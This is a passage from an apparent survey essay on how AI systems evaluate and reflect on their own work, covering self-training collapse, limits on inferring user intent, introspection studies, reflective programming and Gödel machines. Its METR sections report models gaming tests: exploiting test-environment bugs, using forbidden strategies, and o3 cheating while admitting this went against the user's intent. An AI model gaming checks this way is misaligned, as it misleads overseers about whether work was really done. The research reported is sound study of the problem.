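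As with the programs for the anti-missile system, the overall error rate matters less than whether the errors coincide. However, this finding applies to single updates. Over 20 steps of training, majority voting raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer on a standard maths test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with an answer key raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than they would have by chance. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

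Twenty steps is also far too few to show the collapses that other researchers found after hundreds of steps. The results are probably consistent, because a model's mistakes can become more alike during training. At first a model may get different problems wrong for different reasons, but once it answers "0" to everything, it makes the same mistake on every problem, and nothing in the batch cancels it out.

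### When the gains last

Most attempts to avoid collapse only delay it. He et al. tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and adjusted the training settings for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. The model's starting ability affects the timing. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in maths stayed stable under long training, and only on maths problems with majority voting as the reward. It collapsed when rewarded for confidence.

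Training on few problems is safer. Over 600 steps, models that trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those that trained on 512 or more collapsed. With a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a problem on every attempt, so every attempt earns the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. A small set suits a developer who wants to adapt a model to particular questions, but it doesn't offer a way to keep improving the model.

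Shafayat and colleagues found three other ways to preserve the gains. A developer can stop training when accuracy peaks, and a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to detect the peak. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for at least three passes through them. The developer can also use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. This worked about as well as updating the votes and was more stable, since the model can't raise its reward by changing the labels. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but after some training they produced much less of the correct update.

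Training a model on its own judgements may keep improving it for longer when the task is much easier to check than to do. He et al. used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. They trained a model on its own judgements of its solutions. Around step 200 these judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The recovery is encouraging, but the study used small models and a single kind of puzzle, where correctness is exactly defined.

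### Reflection without a score

A loop can also fail to improve an answer when there is no score to exploit. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to keep improving their own answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. Half of the 144 ten-round sequences involved only self-criticism, while the other half included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact check.

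DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. With self-criticism alone, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with an outside check, change rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

DeVilling concludes from this that there is a structural limit on self-correction: without outside evidence, a model can rephrase its answer but can't learn anything from thinking about it again. The experiment doesn't establish that, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it, so less editing could mean either success or stagnation. Accuracy would distinguish the two, but DeVilling says only that it stayed stable or declined slightly on the arithmetic and coding tasks, and gives no figures. The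 prompts also told the models not to add new information, except during the outside check, so some of the decline in editing, and some of the rebound, may be the models following instructions.

The theoretical argument also has a gap, because a model that rereads its answer can still work out something new, even though it receives no new evidence about the world. Someone who has guessed that 83 × 97 is 8041 can correct the guess by doing the multiplication, without consulting anyone. Reasoning models do much the same when they recover from planted errors. DeVilling also attributes the effect to the way language models produce text one fragment at a time, but all three models in the experiment work that way, so there was no other kind of model to compare them with.

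DeVilling's narrower finding is that small models asked to improve an answer repeatedly soon make only minor changes and gain little accuracy. This is plausible, though DeVilling acknowledges that larger models might behave differently. When the text stops changing, a developer has reason to end the loop, but can't tell from this whether the final answer is right.

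## Why can a check that finds every error still miss what people meant?

Suppose an evaluator had no blind spots and nobody optimised against it, so it caught every way an output broke its specification. The administrator who forgot to mention legal holds would still lose the accounts she wanted to keep, because the script followed her instruction exactly.

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether an output meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the output is what the person wanted. An evaluator can verify a script by comparing it with the instruction, since it has both. To validate the script, the evaluator would have to compare it with the administrator's intent, but it has only evidence of that intent: the wording of her request, the files it can open, and what it learned in training about people who make such requests.

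### The limit on reflection

Let *W* be what the person wants, *E* all the evidence the system holds about it, and *V* the system's final verdict after any amount of reflection. If the verdict depends on what the person wants only through the evidence, the three form a chain:

*W* → *E* → *V*

A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(*W*; *V*) ≤ I(*W*; *E*)

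Here I(*W*; *E*) is the number of bits by which the evidence reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. Processing the evidence, even through a hundred rounds of critique and revision, can preserve this information or lose some of it, but can't add to it.

Suppose that 100 administrators at different companies give an agent the same instruction about inactive accounts, and that their databases look alike. Seventy want every inactive account gone. The other 30 want the accounts of former employees to stay, because a court may ask for the records. The agent has the same evidence in all 100 cases, so it can't tell the two groups apart. If it deletes the former employees' accounts with probability *q*, its chance of doing what the administrator wanted is

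0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

The agent's chance of being right is highest, at 70%, when *q* is 1, meaning that it always picks the likelier reading. An agent that picked each reading as often as administrators meant it would be right only 58% of the time, so reflection could help by raising *q* to 1. After that, more reflection can't raise its accuracy above 70%. The agent might report 99% confidence after ten rounds of review and still be wrong in 30% of cases, always with the administrators who meant the less likely reading. One truthful yes-or-no answer from the administrator would remove the remaining 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

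A second model with the same evidence has the same limit, even if it makes entirely different mistakes. It could do better only if it had learned something relevant that the first model hadn't.

The limit depends on everything the evidence implies, including anything the system has missed. A model that left former employees out of its reasoning can improve by including them. The calculation also assumes that the agent must commit to one reading. It could instead disable the accounts for a month, which might suit both groups, or ask a clarifying question, which would give it new evidence.

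### What training reveals about people

One reply to this argument is that a language model starts with a great deal of evidence about what people want. Its training text includes employment law, company policies on keeping records, and complaints from people whose files disappeared. The administrator forgot to mention legal holds, but they aren't obscure. A model could well name them if a developer asked what an administrator might take for granted when deleting accounts.

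The reply is right about many requests, which look ambiguous but are not. But training mostly supplies knowledge about people in general, and the 70/30 split may remain after the model has used all of it. Whether this company has a legal hold depends on its own circumstances, and the training text can't include a court case that began last week. General knowledge also helps least when people want something unusual, since it favours the common reading.

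### Telling preferences from mistakes

Another limitation of training text is that it records what people said and did rather than what they wanted. Suppose the company's logs show that the administrator herself once deleted an account under legal hold. A system that learned from the logs could conclude either that she doesn't mind losing such accounts or that she made a mistake, because the logs fit both explanations.

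Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is very general. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns these wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases and errors. The behaviour is a policy π, which gives the action the person takes in each situation, so

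*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly, which no real observer could. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into π. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the administrator's behaviour are among the simplest.

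| What she wants | How she chooses | What the deleted account meant to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habits | She didn't care either way |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly | She wanted it gone |
| To avoid everything she does | By always picking the worst option | She wanted to keep it, like every other account she has deleted |

These explanations are short because any program that contains a planner and a reward function can also produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. A few extra lines of code then turn the behaviour into any row of the table. So none of the three explanations can be much longer than the shortest one that fits the behaviour.

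A sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length. Take the correct planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before acting. Writing −*p* for the planner that does this,

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The behaviour is identical, but a system that tried to satisfy −*R* would work towards everything the person wants to avoid.

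*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) connects this result to information theory. It compares the uncertainty (entropy, H) about the two parts with the uncertainty about the behaviour:

H(*R*, *p*) > H(π)

The planner and reward function together determine the behaviour, but different pairs can produce the same behaviour, so someone who knows everything about the behaviour still can't tell which pair produced it. According to the paper, an observer who also knew the planner could deduce the preferences, so the observer is missing an account of how the person goes wrong.

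Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

### Is simplicity really no help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has a gap. They prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, but Occam's razor could still work if the correct explanation were the shortest. They argue that it isn't, because a sensible account of a person has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. But they call this part of the argument mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so a long explanation might still be the shortest one that produces it. Similar reasoning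 would also seem to undermine physics, where a list of everything that has ever happened fits the data as well as any law, yet physicists reasonably trust simple laws.

The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't rely on the conjecture. A standard way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the reversal adds three bits, the reversed explanation is one-eighth as probable as the original. If these were the only two candidates, it would have a one-in-nine chance of being true. Watching the person longer wouldn't change this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The proof doesn't even establish which of the two is shorter.

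A very weak assumption is enough to rule out the reversal. One example, which nearly everyone would accept, is that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. A system would need more specific assumptions to settle whether the administrator's deletion was a mistake.

Another objection is that people routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Language models may pick up the same assumptions from human writing, which is full of regrets, apologies and advice. If the administrator once wrote "I deleted that by mistake", a reader who assumes that people usually mean such statements has strong evidence that the deletion was unintended. The result concerns a learner guided only by simplicity, so it is weak evidence that today's models will badly misread people.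 But it does mean that a model can't test all its assumptions about people by observing more of their behaviour.

Some ambiguity remains even if people never make mistakes. Someone who carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may just expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour can fit different combinations of a person's preferences, their beliefs about what will happen, and how much they care about the future. Researchers can sometimes infer the beliefs by assuming the preferences, for example that a player serving in a game wants to win it.

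Inferring what people want from their behaviour is harder because they are inconsistent about time. Many people would choose £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would choose £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. A person who discounted the future at a constant rate would choose the same way both times. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that methods that infer preferences from behaviour alone can't learn enough about agents without a constant rate to identify the best course of action for them.

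### Code that passes its tests

In programming, researchers can measure how far a specification departs from what people want by comparing two assessments of the same code. Automated tests can score it, and the people who run the project can judge whether they would use it.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

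Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken people. The sample is very small, the reviewers didn't work on the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

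METR (2026) improved on this in March with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses tests to score fixes for real software problems. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes.

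METR used that 68% as a baseline, so a model whose fixes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

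METR doesn't take this as proof that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The 68% baseline also means that maintainers often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions. Human approval is therefore an imperfect measure of what people want from a project, though it is better evidence than a set of tests.

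The limit on reflection doesn't explain most of these rejections. METR judged that the tasks in the first study required no private information, and the projects published their standards, so an evaluator could have checked the documentation and formatting. The tests didn't cover them. Reviewing an output against a broader specification would probably help here, but it wouldn't help an agent that had no evidence of a legal hold.

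A specification can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests in coding benchmarks can reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change rather than any correct solution. METR found little of this in a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests. Its maintainers disagreed with the rejection on only one of 27 problems.

### When cheating counts as success

Tests can also pass work that violates a task's explicit rules. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended.

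The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three rows describe the same model on the same set of tasks. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest because METR took the scores at face value for the highest and considered what the tasks' designers wanted for the lowest. METR considers none of the figures robust, partly because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its usual method also depends on detecting cheating, so any it missed would have counted as success.

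### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

Models that cheat don't necessarily misunderstand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. After o3 planned to cheat on one programming task, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This supports the view that models learn a lot about what people want, but here that knowledge didn't stop o3 from planning to cheat.

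Stating the intent more clearly didn't help either. METR added various instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt told the model to use only methods the designer had probably intended. That is 16 runs against 19, so the increase could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

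METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on its general set of tasks, but far more often on a set where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. METR also acknowledges that the stakes in its prompt were contrived and that o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real. But o3 is an old model, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the problem has persisted.

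METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and cheating sometimes earns one. A model could then learn what users want in one part of its training and learn to pursue high scores in another. Asking the model about intent may also bring up knowledge it didn't use when making its original plan. Under either explanation, the model had the knowledge, just as models could correct errors in a user's message that they couldn't correct in their own.

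A developer could have the software around o3 ask the same question about the plan and stop whenever the answer is "no". This check would have blocked the plan in all ten trials. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted, so the check would have let the cheating through. Training the model on its answers would bring back the problem of optimising against an evaluator, and METR warns that it could make the remaining cheating harder to detect.

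### Can a model explain its own reasons?

Anyone who read both a request and a plan could judge whether they fit, so a model can do this without self-knowledge, but it needs self-knowledge to explain why it chose the plan. Developers who want to fix the cause of a poor fit would like to ask the model for that explanation, which is useful only if it reflects what actually happened inside the model.

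Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four requirements for a model to be introspectively aware of an internal state. The model's report about the state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. If a model says it is a language model because its developers trained it to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output, and it must have registered the state internally before reporting it. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on the last requirement.

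To test grounding, Lindsey changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report about that state changed too. He recorded the model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. But Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and even the best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

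In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's claim about its intentions evidently depended on its internal state, which is a sign of real introspection, but the claim was false because Lindsey had written the word.

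Explanations of ordinary decisions are more useful than the 20% figure might suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

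gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

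But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason for its first answer.

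*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a more sceptical position paper, argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. Lindsey's results are evidence that this claim doesn't hold in every case. The results of Mayne and colleagues are less decisive, because an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause. For example, a model might state a common medical rule of thumb that its answers usually happen to follow.

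In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a model to make decisions according to certain preferences and asked it about those preferences in a separate session. The model acted on the preferences long before it could describe them correctly, although its descriptions eventually improved without training aimed at them. A model partway through such training can therefore describe its preferences incorrectly without having learned to deceive anyone.

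*Introspective Coupling* (2026) recommends checking that a model's explanations causally track its behaviour before treating them as evidence about its decisions. It leaves open whether explanations that pass this test would stay faithful if the model later learned to be dishonest.

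## What did earlier designers of reflective agents mean by reflection?

Developers can't guarantee that a language model's explanation of its own decision matches what happened inside it. In the 1980s, some designers of programming languages tried to build in that guarantee. They wanted a program to contain an accurate description of itself and to behave differently as soon as the description changed. Designers of software agents later wanted their agents to have more, including knowledge of other people and of social norms. Current models that draft, criticise and revise can do some of what both groups hoped for, without most of the parts those designers thought necessary.

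### A description that changes the program

An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, keeps a record of which step comes next, but most programs can't see that record. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) designed a language called 3-LISP to change this. A 3-LISP program can stop, get a description of what it was just doing, edit the description, and continue according to the edited version. Smith called this procedural reflection.

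Reflection works only if information flows both ways. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, illustrated this with a canoeist who capsizes. The canoeist has to remember what happened just before the accident, and the conclusions drawn from it have to change how he or she paddles next time. Smith also compared this two-way flow to a magic kingdom where any cake gives you its recipe and any recipe gives you its cake.

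Smith and the computer scientist Pattie Maes both called this two-way link a causal connection. Maes explained it with a robot arm in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987). If someone pushes the arm, the position stored in the controlling program changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. By her definition, a program is reflective when it is causally connected in this way to a representation of itself.

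Suppose the account-deletion script contained a description of its own procedure, including the line "compare dates as text". If the script were reflective, the interpreter would use that line whenever it compared two dates. A checking routine could read the line to learn how the script really compares dates, and fix the error by changing "text" to "calendar dates". If the line were only in a manual, correcting it would not stop the script from deleting the wrong accounts.

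Maes separated the object level, where a program works on a problem in the outside world, from the reflective level, where it works on its own computation. For example, a developer might want a program made of hundreds of if-then rules to print each rule it applies. She could add a print command to every rule, or, in a reflective language, add one rule about rules that prints whichever rule is about to run. Maes also warned against mixing the levels. If a program's entry for a book has a field called "Author", it may be unclear whether the field names the writer of the book or the programmer who made the entry. Maes's language, 3-KRS, kept information about the entry itself in a separate "meta-object".

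The simplest way to keep a self-description accurate is to run the program from it, so that there is no second version to fall out of date. Smith and Maes both did this. But the description then has to be both easy to reason about and fast to run, and these requirements often conflict. Maes described an alternative, declarative reflection, in which the description is a set of statements the program must satisfy, such as a time limit, and the interpreter has to work out how to comply. She considered it an open question how far this could work.

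Neither approach gives a program a way to check whether it is doing the right thing. A script with a perfect description of its own procedure still has no information about legal holds. Smith limited his thesis to what he called the "selfish" part of reflection, a system's dealings with its own structures, and left out reasoning about the system's situation in the world. He also argued that a program can examine itself only in terms of a theory that its designers have to supply, and that it always relies on a background it isn't examining at that moment. The program can therefore miss mistakes in the theory or the background.

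### Agents with beliefs, plans and self-models

Designers of software agents worked on the part Smith had left out. A belief-desire-intention agent stores what it takes to be true, what it would like to achieve, and the plans it has committed to. For example, a delivery robot might believe the lift is broken, want to get a parcel to the second floor, and intend to use the ramp. If it learns that the lift is working again, it can change its plan.

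In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) call this deliberation rather than reflection. The robot chooses between routes, but it has no model of itself and doesn't consider the wider setting, such as whether people are asleep near the ramp. They cite a survey of these agents that found only one paper implementing reflection. In that paper, reflection meant choosing a method of deliberation to suit the circumstances.

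Researchers in computational self-awareness designed systems that could build models of themselves and update them while running. These models can be very simple. A phone that records whether its charging port is wet has a self-model with one entry, and a phone that learns how it usually charges, and adjusts as the battery ages, has a slightly richer one. Some robots go further and simulate themselves in their surroundings before they move. Researchers call such a simulation a consequence engine, because the robot can use it to reject an action that would turn out badly.

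### Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective layer

Lewis and Sarkadi combine these ideas in one design, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2024. They begin with chess. A good player mostly needs planning and memory to play a stranger on the internet, but playing a child also takes patience and some idea of how the child understands the game. A good teacher might think back over earlier games and choose moves that lead to new positions. Lewis and Sarkadi conclude that reflection includes deciding which abilities a situation calls for, as well as using them well.

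Their second example is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring decisions and that discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. Recruiters had handed part of their work to a tool that, unlike them, could not ask whether a decision was fair or socially acceptable.

Lewis and Sarkadi propose a separate layer for reflection, placed above an ordinary learning agent that selects actions and improves from feedback. The layer monitors what the agent is about to do and can intervene. One advantage is that the agent doesn't have to relearn its whole task when a norm changes, because the layer can check actions against the new norm and request an alternative. They divide the layer's abilities into four tiers, each building on the one before. The examples here use a hypothetical recruiting agent.

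| Tier | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governing actions | Use models of itself and others to ask "what if?", and block some actions | Blocks a shortlist that leaves out nearly all the women |
| 2. Learning from experience | Build and update those models as events occur | Learns of a new rule against asking about past salaries |
| 3. Proposing alternatives | Suggest several ways forward, including safe ways to stop | Suggests hiding names, or passing the decision to a person |
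| 4. Re-representing models | Put what it knows into a new form and resolve contradictions | Connects several separate complaints as one kind of discrimination |

Eight information loops link the layer to the rest of the agent. The simplest sends an intended action to the layer, which allows or blocks it. Another reports blocked actions to the learning system, so that the agent stops proposing similar ones. Two loops bring in new norms and preferences from the agent's surroundings or its designers. In others, the agent checks whether it is stuck, whether a different reward would better serve its larger goals, or whether it could learn in another way. The last loop lets the layer revise its own models. Lewis and Sarkadi suggest that combining loops could produce more complex behaviour, such as curiosity.

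Many of the components exist, but Lewis and Sarkadi didn't build the combined system, so there is no evidence that it would have caught the recruiting tool's bias. They also list large unsolved problems, including how to write down values in a form a machine can use while respecting people's disagreements about them. They say such a layer would not relieve people of responsibility for what the system does.

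### How a model that revises its work compares

Lewis and Sarkadi argue that ordinary neural networks, including ones that generate fake faces, can't reflect because their feedback loops never operate on a higher level than the task. A language model that criticises its own draft is harder to classify, because the criticism is about both the task and the model's own work.

Such a model can do much of what the first tier describes. It can reject a draft, and the software around it can refuse to run a script until it passes review. The "what if?" step is more of an imitation. If a developer asks what would happen if the script ran, the model's prediction comes from the same network that wrote the script, so it may repeat the mistake about dates. Running the script on a copy of the database would be much closer to a robot's consequence engine.

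AI systems that check their own work only partly learn from experience. Agents that save notes on their failures, as in Reflexion, have a readable record that they can update as they work. But the basic method doesn't test whether an old note is still true, and a note has no effect unless it is included in a later prompt. Training on revised answers has a more lasting effect, but it changes the generator and the evaluator together, and developers can't read what was learned as a list of lessons.

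A language model can easily propose alternative plans. A prompt can also tell it to check whether it is stuck, though the agents that attempted open-ended research did not follow similar instructions. A model revising an answer cannot change how it learns. Karpathy's AutoResearch agent can edit a training script, but the script trains a different model.

The fourth tier is the hardest to assess. A model can turn a word problem into equations or reorganise its notes into a table, and the new form may expose an error. However, this changes only the text the model is working from. A model that misunderstands a date format could write a table of formats and still make the same mistake in its next session.

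A language model also lacks the separate models of itself, of other people and of current norms that Lewis and Sarkadi's design requires. It may represent all of these, but in one set of weights, with no separate norms component that a developer could inspect and correct. The nearest substitutes are documents in the prompt, such as a list of principles or a profile of the user. A developer can edit these separately, but the same network that writes the draft interprets all of them.

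A prompt that describes the model, such as "You check dates carefully", is a little like Maes's declarative reflection, because it states how the system should behave and leaves the system to comply. But no interpreter guarantees that it will. Retraining the model also doesn't update the prompt, and the model's own descriptions of itself can be out of date afterward. In one case, a model acted on newly trained preferences long before it could report them.

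A separate self-model might be unnecessary if the network can already introspect well enough. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and could even be better at introspection than people. Lindsey's experiments give this only limited support. Even if the model introspected well, a reflective layer built on the same model as the agent would share many of the agent's blind spots.

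### Could the layer notice a breach of social norms?

Lewis and Sarkadi say that the recruiting tool couldn't correct itself because it couldn't reflect on prevailing norms. This is true, but a reflective layer would also have needed the right facts and the right norm to do any better.

The facts would have been hard to get from single decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 20 of the women. There might be a plausible reason for rejecting each of the other 80 women. To detect the pattern, the layer would need the gender, qualifications and result of every applicant, but an employer may have removed gender from the records to make the process fairer.

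Finding the norm is even harder. Lewis and Sarkadi suggest that an agent could learn norms from signs, spoken instructions and people's behaviour. But Amazon's tool learned its bias from people's behaviour. A layer that learned from the same hiring managers might treat preferring men as the norm and approve every shortlist. The layer would need a source that could contradict the managers, such as employment law, a company policy or a complaint.

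*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explains that programmers of older agent systems had to translate norms into formal logic by hand. Language models could avoid this work because they can reason about norms in ordinary language. But developers may still supply the norms. In *Cultural Compass* (2026), a model receives a list of cultural norms, picks out the relevant ones, and checks a chatbot's response against them. People can inspect and correct such a list, but the check can't find violations of norms that aren't on it.

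An agent can also know a norm and fail to see that it applies. *NormAct* (2026) gives agents an everyday task without mentioning the relevant norm, which they have to work out from visible details such as who owns an object. Descriptions of the relevant details and cues written for the scene improved Gemini 3 Pro's compliance more than general norms retrieved from a collection did. Giving a reflective layer better rules may therefore help less than getting it to notice the relevant details of a situation.

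Two studies suggest that current agents are poor at learning norms by watching. *NormGym* (2026) tested agents on the unfamiliar norms of a community. The agents learned from their own violations but not from seeing others obey or break the rules, and training barely improved this. Learning to predict which actions were permissible for themselves and for others helped somewhat, which modestly supports Lewis and Sarkadi's idea of modelling both.

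In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to follow a group's hidden norm to gain access to the other agents' answers and reasoning. The language models also copied behaviour that the norm didn't require, and kept copying it when the researchers penalised them. An agent like this has trouble telling a group's rules from its habits, and the recruiting tool needed to make that distinction.

An agent that learns only from its own violations has to break a norm before learning it. This may be acceptable for minor etiquette, but not for deleting evidence or turning away job applicants. The agent also has to find out that it has broken the norm, and rejected applicants rarely learn enough about the other candidates to complain.

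## Can an agent justify trusting its own reasoning?

A 3-LISP program could rewrite its own procedure, but the language gave it no way to establish that the new version was better. One remedy is to let a program change itself only after it proves that the change would help. Such a program might miss many improvements, but it would never accept a harmful change as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true. Researchers who tried to design one found that it has great difficulty justifying trust in its own future proofs. Some looked for weaker kinds of self-trust, and others replaced proof with testing.

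### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. The axioms also include a utility function *u*, which measures how well things are expected to go, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

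The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites along with proofs about them. It stops when it has proved that, for some candidate,

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which can replace almost any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality includes all the rewrites the machine might find later, so if waiting would lead to something better, the inequality is false and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" for this reason, but the phrase means only that switching now is better than continuing this particular search.

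Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. In an inconsistent system, every statement has a proof, including the statement that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement.

The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that it's worthwhile to double the speed of a proof-searching routine if making the change takes a tiny part of the machine's lifetime. But few useful software changes are so easy to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This reply is weak because engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but couldn't prove to be improvements.

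### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, such that a computer can check any proof. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The statement

□φ → φ

then means "if *T* proves φ, φ is true". If *T*'s axioms are true, every statement of this form is true as well. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove such a statement only when it is no use:

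if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". If *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* already proves φ. The theorem applies to any standard theory that includes basic arithmetic, which is enough for *T* to describe its own proofs.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ", and suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ.

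1. If *T* proved ψ, it would also prove that it had done so, since checking a proof is mechanical. According to ψ, φ follows from that, so *T* would prove φ. *T* is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so *T* ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. Adding the assumption that □φ → φ gives *T* ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
3. But "□ψ → φ" is exactly what ψ states, so *T* ⊢ ψ.
4. Since *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

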